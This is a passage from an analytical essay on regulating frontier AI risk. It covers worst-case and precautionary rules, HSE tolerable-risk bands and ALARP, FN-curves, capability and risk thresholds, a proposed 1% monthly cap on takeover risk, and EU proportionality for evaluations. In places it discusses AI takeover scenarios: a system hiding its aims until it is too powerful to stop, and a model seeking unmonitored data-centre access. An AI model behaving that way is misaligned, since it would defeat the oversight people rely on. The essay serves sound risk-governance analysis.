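Critics say that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions are expensive. Sunstein largely accepts this, and he asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks the worst-case rule makes most sense when:

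- one option's worst case is much worse than the other's;
- the options don't differ hugely in what people could gain from them;
- following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses.

Officials can often answer these questions without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. A government following the worst-case rule would ban it. Sunstein thinks officials could reasonably risk losing $10 million for the chance of such a large gain. In the example above, strong effort at a cost of 10 meets his conditions because it avoids a loss of 100 and never wastes more than 10. Strong effort would be much harder to defend at a cost of 50.

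Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that regulators would generally make people worse off by adopting the rule. One reason is that budgets are limited. Suppose a society faces ten catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities and ten lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends its whole budget on removing the first catastrophic hazard, it will have nothing left for the lesser hazards that are almost certain to occur.

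Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow the worst-case rule. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when probabilities are completely unknown, since nobody can show that the worst case is unlikely. He accepts that it has force when people know the range in which the probability lies. If a government knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05% but considers only how bad the disaster would be, it ignores information it has.

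Caution can also have a catastrophic worst case. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Restrictions in democracies might also leave authoritarian states to develop the technology. If doing nothing and imposing a strict ban could each lead to a loss of 100, the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer either.

The government then has to judge which catastrophe is more plausible and how much each policy would change its likelihood. It may be able to do this roughly, for example if the evidence that dangerous AI could escape control is stronger than the evidence that only AI could stop the next pandemic, or the reverse. But these are judgements about probability, which the worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

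### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties and laws use the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The most extreme form of the principle would prohibit any activity that might endanger the public until the activity's supporters proved it safe, which would rule out most new technology.

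The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a more moderate approach. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as fully as they can. The principle applies if they then have reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should also consider the views of credible scientists who are in the minority.

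Any measures they adopt should be:

- proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen;
- free of discrimination between comparable cases;
- consistent with measures already taken in similar areas;
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting;
- open to review as the science develops;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission doesn't aim for zero risk. It thinks a total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes the only possible response, and that officials should consider less restrictive measures that give the same protection. They can also fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing. When officials examine costs and benefits, they include an economic analysis where possible but give public health more weight than economic considerations.

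EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers in the EU must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for products such as medicines and pesticides. When officials take precautionary action, they may instead require the producer to show that the product is safe. The Commission sets no general rule for when to do this, so officials must decide case by case.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* tries to answer a well-known objection to the precautionary principle. Critics say that a weak version is trivial, since nobody sensible demands certainty before taking precautions. They say that a strong version contradicts itself, since a government that must avoid anything that might cause serious harm must also avoid regulations that might do so.

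Steel responds by stating the precautionary principle more exactly. Each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must then be consistent, meaning the same version of the principle must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, the government should prefer the less costly.

One version would require governments to stop any activity if some scientific evidence suggests that it could kill a million people. This version would support a permanent ban on AI systems that met that standard. But it would also count against the ban if equally good evidence suggested that the ban would block medicines that could save a million lives. A requirement to test systems before release might pass if no comparable evidence linked the delay to a million deaths.

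This improves on the worst-case rule because people who propose a precaution must examine its own dangers by the same standard. Steel describes proportionality as matching a precaution's aggressiveness to the plausibility and severity of the threat. This is close to the Asilomar principle, but with plausibility instead of a numerical probability.

The consistency test depends on what counts as catastrophic, however, and a reviewer of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never defines the term. Steel treats climate change as potentially catastrophic because millions could suffer, but not a carbon tax, because it would cost an estimated 1–3.5% of world GDP by 2050. The reviewer asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. People who disagree about which harms are catastrophic could apply the test correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about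 a long halt to AI development.

### Policies that work in many futures

In robust decision making, planners look for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, rather than the one that is best on average. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method for long-term problems. Analysts use a computer model to test a candidate policy under many sets of assumptions and find the conditions in which it fails. They then try to repair the policy and test it again.

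In the example above, strong effort prevents all the damage, which is a generous assumption. Suppose it prevents only a share, e, of the damage if AI is dangerous. It then costs:

10 + 100(1 − e)

If the government accepts any cost up to 30, strong effort succeeds when e, the share of damage it prevents, is at least 80%. If it prevents only half the damage, the cost is 60. Because the policy fails when e is too low, analysts might add emergency measures that cost 5 and halve whatever damage remains. The total cost is then 15 + 50(1 − e), which is acceptable when e is at least 70%. If AI turns out to be safe, the government has spent 15 instead of 10.

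Finding the weakness and the cost of repairing it required no probabilities. But people still have to decide which futures to test and what counts as acceptable. If a planner tests only futures in which AI progress is slow, many weak policies will look robust. To choose between a policy that fails when AI is uncontrollable and one that fails when AI is harmless, the government also needs some view of which is more likely.

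### Waiting to learn

Another possibility is to wait for better evidence. If the government could find out for certain whether AI was dangerous before any harm occurred, it would spend 10 on strong effort only if it needed to. However, the catastrophe might come first. If q is the chance of that happening when AI is dangerous, the expected cost of waiting is:

p × [100q + 10(1 − q)]

If p is 20% and q, the chance that the catastrophe comes first, is zero, waiting has an expected loss of 2, compared with 10 for strong effort now. Waiting still has the lower expected loss as long as q is below about 44%. If p is 50%, q must be below about 11%.

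A government that doesn't know p probably doesn't know q either. Sunstein notes that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes the losses from delay hard to calculate. Under the worst-case rule, the government should never wait if the catastrophe might come first, because waiting could then lead to a loss of 100.

There is a stronger case for acting early when the harm would be permanent and the precaution can be reversed. A government can lift a temporary limit on releasing AI systems if they prove safe, but it can't undo an extinction. The European Commission similarly argues that when harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, clear evidence comes too late to prevent the exposure that caused them.

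The argument can also favour waiting, because some precautions are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to outlast the reasons for them. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A law written for today's AI systems could likewise leave regulators with the wrong powers over later ones.

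Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments start now to build their ability to regulate, but leave most restrictions until there is evidence that they are necessary. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, obtain information from developers and prepare flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable may be too late for a measured response. Early spending preserves the option to act without committing the government to use it.

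Their case for preparation is persuasive, but they go further and say governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount" on it. They argue that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost a thousand times over. This expected-value argument relies on a guessed probability, which is the weakness their strategy is meant to avoid. It also doesn't show which preparations should come first when staff and money are limited.

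### Resilience and failures that nobody survives

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. They don't think a compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't would produce such policies, because some measures against one danger make others worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same vulnerable model.

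They would concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and research on how criminals actually use AI. They call these "no regret" policies because the measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. In the strict sense used in the regret table, the policies still have a small regret if nothing goes wrong, since the government has to pay for them.

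A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, not by restricting access to computers. To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

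They argue that restrictions are brittle by comparison. If models that anyone can download are only months behind the most advanced ones, a restriction delays access by only a few months, and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could end that delay. But they admit that governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together. A plan may also fail if it depends on better government than a country has.

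One group of their recommendations doesn't clearly pass their own test. They favour wider access to AI, including models that anyone can download, though they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that stops future releases still can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

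The main weakness of resilience as a general strategy is that someone has to survive to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, and a country can rebuild after a war. But nobody would be left to learn from the failure after human extinction, and people might be unable to act on what they learned after a permanent loss of control. Measures that limit damage after an accident can't reduce the loss from either event.

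This doesn't count against everything Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their definition of resilience includes making harm less likely when a shock occurs, and DNA screening could stop a pandemic before it started. Resilience can also stop a recoverable disaster from becoming an unrecoverable one, if there is time to intervene between the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that time to exist because they think organisations will give AI systems important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. They regard a sudden takeover by a superintelligence as speculative. Someone who thinks a system could hide its aims until it was too powerful to stop would expect no such warning, and would want limits on developing or releasing it in addition to resilience. Until that question is settled, both sides can support early-warning systems and DNA screening while disagreeing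 about whether those measures are enough.

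## Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors first limit the risk that an operator may impose on anyone, and they weigh a safeguard's costs against its benefits only for risks below that limit. Without a limit, a very profitable factory could pass a cost-benefit test while giving a few of its workers a high chance of dying.

### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. HSE first set out its approach for nuclear power in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, the approach covers hazards of every kind and has three bands:

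| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

The stricter limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. An operator can't use the benefits to justify a risk above the limit, though HSE allows exceptions, such as emergency crews saving lives. One in a million is tiny compared with the risk of dying from any cause, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

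Risks rarely exceed the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 agricultural workers died in workplace accidents, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE chose that limit with the hardest-to-control activities in mind, and it treats all these figures as guidelines. Most decisions are therefore about risks in the middle band.

HSE combined several rules because each one fails when used alone. A fixed limit may force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost. HSE's example is furniture makers having to keep their factories as clean as pharmaceutical plants.

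### The gross disproportion test

The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the operator must adopt a measure unless its costs far exceed its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

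HSE has no formula for the cases in between, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave to the Sizewell inquiry. A safety measure's costs can be up to three times its benefits when workers are at risk, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The margin grows with the risk because the 1949 court held that cost should count for less when the danger is greater.

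HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a decision about a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers estimate the probability of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. No one's risk of dying in an explosion is above 1 in 100,000 a year, so the risk is in the tolerable band and the company can compare costs with benefits.

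| Harm avoided | Number of people | Value each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Each benefit is the number of people times the 2003 value, times 1 in 100,000, times 25 years. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even for a major explosion, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

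Suppose a new valve would eliminate the risk for £60,000. That is 6.5 times the benefit, so the valve fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company must still install it if it is required to spend up to 10 times the benefit. If the valve would only halve the risk, the cost would be 13 times the benefit and the company could refuse. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives a value of £2.26 million per death. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would be worth £11,320, and the most the company might have to spend would rise above £113,000.

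The calculation would be irrelevant if the explosion had a probability of 1 in 500 a year and was certain to kill the workers nearest to it. Their annual risk of death would be above 1 in 1,000, and HSE doesn't accept cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. A company also can't use it to avoid a precaution that is already good practice in the industry.

Applying gross disproportion to AI could change which safety measures are justified as much as a new estimate of the danger would. On Jones's baseline assumptions, a safety programme costing $100 billion a year would cost nearly three times what its benefits are worth. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but pass one that allowed costs of up to three times the benefits. ALARP would also change who pays, because it places the duty to reduce a risk on whoever creates it.

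### Accidents that kill many people at once

The risk to each neighbour of a plant can be below 1 in 10,000 a year even if a single accident there could kill thousands of them. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents at a single industrial site. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

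To check accidents of every size, engineers draw an FN-curve, which plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines the line by its starting point, its slope and any cut-offs. Leaving out the cut-offs, the rule is:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the slope. If C is 1 in 1,000 a year, the limits are:

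| Deaths | Limit per year, slope of 1 | Limit per year, slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² |

If the limit line has a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if the slope is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Supporters of the steeper line argue that one disaster can shock a whole country or destroy a community that could have recovered from several smaller accidents.

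Regulators' limits on tolerable risk can differ by a factor of 100,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to limit lines of any slope, arguing that they can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent judgements. A made-up case with a slope of 1 and the same C shows how a line can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. Plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. This is just above the limit, so Plant A fails. Plant B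 could have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve touches the line at each size without crossing it. Plant B passes, although its expected loss is 3.7 deaths every thousand years, compared with 1.1 for Plant A.

The inconsistency appears when a company has to choose between two designs. Suppose one has a frequency of 1.5 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 100 people, and the other has a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 for an accident that kills 10. Both are 50% over the limit. If the company tosses a coin to decide which to build, each frequency is halved and the combined curve stays below the limit, so the regulator would tolerate a random choice between two designs it considers intolerable.

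Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the average harm from accidents. Andrew Evans restated the criticism in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023). A regulator who minimises average harm can still give large accidents extra weight, by counting 1,000 deaths in one accident as more than 1,000 times as bad as a single death. The rule avoids the coin-toss problem, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of protection, so it is a better replacement for the limit line than for the limit on individual risk.

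Nobody could show that the chance of extinction from a new technology was below the limits in the last row of the table, 1 in 8 trillion a year or even 1 in 6.4 × 10²². Ord and colleagues' argument about the particle collider applies here too, since the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far larger than either figure. A regulator who extended these lines to extinction would have to forbid anything that might conceivably cause it.

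### A proposal for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the first full proposal for applying such limits to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They compare three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers set safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. They would use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, because it is easy to measure but a poor predictor of danger.

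They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. The link between the two is a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. For example, suppose society will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that 50 people a year would try to get a model's help with one, and that safeguards would stop 90% of them. If x is the extra chance of success that the model gives each person it helps, the added risk is about:

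50 × 10% × x = 5x

To keep 5x below 1 in 10,000, x must be below 1 in 50,000. The company would set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill where a model gives that much help. If the safeguards didn't work at all, the threshold would have to be ten times stricter.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Companies can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so they are less likely to overspend on one and neglect the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Regulators can set a limit without specifying safeguards that may soon be out of date.

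But a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the steps in a risk scenario, so that no assessor can easily steer the final number. For example, one might estimate the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker releases it. Regulators may also need to make their own estimates.

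They worry most that AI risk estimates are unreliable, so they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, because the choice depends on how a society values lives, future generations and the benefits of AI.

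How strict a risk threshold is depends on which dangers it covers as well as on the number. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, about the same total. If an AI regulator set separate limits for dozens of dangers without adding them up, each limit could look strict while the total risk was high.

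### A cap of 1% per month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests several ways to slow American AI development. One is that the government might require each company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. This would limit the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

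The figure comes from an example. The group supposes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Developing AI at that speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the assessors in place, the United States could lower this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. If three companies each have a hazard rate of h for 18 months, there are 54 company-months, and humanity must get through all of them:

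(1 − h)⁵⁴ = 60%

h = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) = 0.94%

That is roughly 1% per month. By the same calculation, a 75% chance of takeover is about 2.5% per company per month, so the cap would remove a little over 60% of the monthly risk.

Because the cap is monthly, the total risk depends on how long the period lasts and how many companies take part. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, the total risk from three companies at 1% would be 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a cap of 0.57%. With six companies at 1% for 18 months, the total would be 66%. The group expects risk to be lower early in the period, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

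Aviation is far stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% per month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour. That is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, even though an AI takeover could kill everyone and an air crash kills hundreds of people at most. The comparison isn't exact, since many aircraft fly at once and there would be only a few AI companies. If airliners flew 100 million hours a year, the limit would still allow such a failure about once a decade.

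The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year the most risk any member of the public should have to bear. A company with a 1% chance per month of causing an AI takeover would have an 11% chance of causing one within a year. If a takeover killed everyone, that company alone would expose each member of the public to more than 1,000 times HSE's limit.

The AI Futures Project calls its own 1% cap "enormously high". It chose that figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone, whereas HSE asks what risk people should have to accept. If no precaution can bring a risk below HSE's limit, HSE considers banning the activity. The AI Futures Project thinks that if one country stopped, others would continue and eventually catch up, so it sees the choice as one between a 40% chance of takeover and something worse. It would tighten the cap if China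 adopted similar rules. Someone who rejects the 75% estimate, or thinks an international halt is achievable, has no reason to accept 1%.

Even a 1% risk limit might be hard to meet. Companies would need plans for a training run that produces a much more capable model than they expected, or for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also need internal rules that stop managers from ignoring warning signs.

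The group has several doubts about enforcement. The assessors' risk estimates would be subjective, and companies would press for lower ones. A hostile government could use this subjectivity to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a simple limit on computing power. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened. If they wait until a billion people are dead, governments may already be powerless to intervene. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on. Finally, a monthly limit would give companies little reason to do safety research whose benefits would come years later.

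### Why developers use capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The wording allowed them to define the thresholds by capabilities instead of estimates of risk, and they have mostly done so. A company can test whether a model finds flaws in software or explains how to grow a pathogen, but it can't test how many people would misuse those abilities or how well hospitals would respond.

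In the biological example above, the company would have to detect a change of 1 in 50,000 in an attacker's chance of success. No practical trial with human volunteers could measure a change that small. A company can more easily describe an ability in words and ask experts whether a model has it.

Capability thresholds that look equally strict can represent very different amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too loose, but it can also be too strict if attackers lack access to the model or the public is well defended.

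Some frameworks barely define acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' policies against a detailed list of criteria, and one policy scored 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to avoid "severe harm" and to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining either term, and its policy had no criterion for the risk from misaligned systems. The assessment recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, preferably as a probability and a severity.

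In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established methods and may undermine them. A company that decides which safeguards are adequate only after testing can adjust its standard to suit the result.

### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

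People committed cyberattacks long before AI could help them, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for every cyberattack. For dangers like this, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. They favor stating this added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

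The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year without advanced AI, and each new model may add up to 0.5 percentage points. The first model raises the chance to 1.5%. If the next developer counts that model as part of the baseline, it can add another 0.5 points, and so on:

| Models released | Risk added by the latest model | Total annual risk |
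|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 6% |

Every developer has complied, but the total risk has risen sixfold. A developer could also argue that its model adds no risk because a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies are allowed to take into account the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

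Fixing the baseline at 1% would stop the total from rising, but the first developer would use up the whole allowance. The second would have to withhold its model even if releasing it would barely change what attackers could do. A regulator could instead cap the total and divide it among developers, much as HSE assesses a chemical site as a whole rather than each storage tank separately. That requires an authority over all the developers, which no single company's framework can provide.

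### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, with safeguards. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

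As Koessler and colleagues describe capability thresholds, a company may release a model above one once it has adequate safeguards. But the Critical label describes the model's abilities. To decide whether the release was tolerable in HSE's sense, a regulator would also need to know how likely attackers are to get past the safeguards and how much damage they could then do, and would need a limit to compare that risk with.

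Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change has the same logic as a moving baseline. As in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described, a pause by one company may remove little risk if its competitors carry on. This reasoning is sound for one company if it predicts the others' behavior correctly. But if every developer adopts the same condition and none has a significant lead, none has to pause, however dangerous their models become.

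Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in August 2026 it said it had suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks to improve security and alignment. A voluntary pause reduces risk while it lasts, but other developers can't rely on it when deciding whether they can pause too.

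## Proportionality in AI law

A law can bind every developer in a market, which no company's own safety policy can do. But every European Union (EU) measure has to be proportionate, which limits how much regulators can demand and so protects companies from excessive rules. The Asilomar principle uses proportionality for the opposite purpose, to require enough effort from the people who create or manage a risk.

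### The EU test

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains that a proportionate measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it has a legitimate aim and is at least minimally effective. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

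Suppose, as a made-up example, that a regulator could require one of three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Expected loss averted | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | €50 million | €20 million |
| B | €50 million | €10 million |
| C | €60 million | €30 million |

Safeguard A fails the EU test because it isn't necessary: B achieves the same for half the burden. B and C both pass the whole test, so the regulator is free to choose either. A regulator who compared expected loss with cost would choose B, since moving from B to C adds €20 million in costs and averts only another €10 million in expected loss.

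The test also doesn't require a regulator to act, because there is no measure to test if the regulator imposes none. Courts give regulators some discretion when a decision depends on a complex assessment of evidence, as decisions about AI usually will.

### Applying the test to AI evaluations

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate "systemic risks", its term for large-scale risks from such models. The European Commission's AI Office therefore has to decide which evaluations it can fairly demand. Mougan and Morlock work there, though they and their co-authors wrote in a personal capacity. Their framework, published in *Science*, draws on workshops that the office held.

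An evaluation is suitable only if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, test abilities that matter for the harm in question and follow sound measurement practice. It should also detect changes in ability, which it can't do if every model passes or every model fails.

To decide whether an evaluation is necessary, the regulator checks whether a less burdensome one would be at least as informative. The burden includes the staff time and computing power needed to develop and run the evaluation, as well as intrusion into the provider's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

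The regulator then weighs the information an evaluation would provide against the burden it would impose. A more demanding evaluation is easier to justify if the model seems dangerous or if the existing risk estimate is uncertain. The provider's size and capacity also matter.

Mougan and colleagues apply the framework to the risk that a criminal will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three evaluations they compare. They give no price but describe its set-up and running costs as low because it is self-contained and uses a simple loop. Its designers insert flaws into code and show the model where to look. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success on the test is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

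Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out real attacks. If it could, it would pass HonestCyberEval 99% of the time, and if it couldn't, it would still pass 40% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous then becomes:

after a fail: (0.2 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.4%

after a pass: (0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 38%

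If a model fails HonestCyberEval, the question is nearly settled, but if it passes, the regulator needs a better evaluation. BountyBench is more realistic and includes a wider range of tasks, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, but it appears to be the most expensive. Each of the three can be necessary, because neither of the other two can provide as much information at a lower burden. The regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk. In the example, about 48% of models would fail HonestCyberEval and avoid the more expensive evaluations.

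This approach saves less effort on the strongest models. OpenAI has already classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so a regulator would probably learn little from a screening test and should start with a harder one. A model's failure on a test is also misleading if the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

Mougan and colleagues measure an evaluation's benefit by the information it provides, which can differ from the expected loss it averts. If a provider would release a model regardless of the result, even a very informative evaluation averts no loss. An evaluation's value therefore depends on what the provider must do in response to the result.

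### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems heavily and leaves most others alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text of the Code's chapter on catastrophic and other systemic risks.

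The chapter applies proportionality to providers as well as regulators. Providers should assess and reduce systemic risks in proportion to those risks, which is close to the Asilomar principle. They have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, but they can use a label such as "moderate" instead of calculating an expected loss.

Providers must also write down how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They can add estimates of risk, but the chapter doesn't require them to use a risk threshold.

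The provider then applies a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra protection before release once it can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks. If better prompting might add 10 percentage points to the model's score and later improvements another 5, the company should act when the model reaches 35%.

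If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider can't go ahead as planned. It must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. This requirement is stricter than a voluntary promise to pause. But each provider proposes its own definition of "acceptable", which it must justify to the AI Office, so two companies could accept very different chances of the same catastrophe.

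The timing is also a weakness. A provider must confirm its criteria within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. By then the provider may have spent most of the training budget, which gives it a reason to choose criteria the model will meet.

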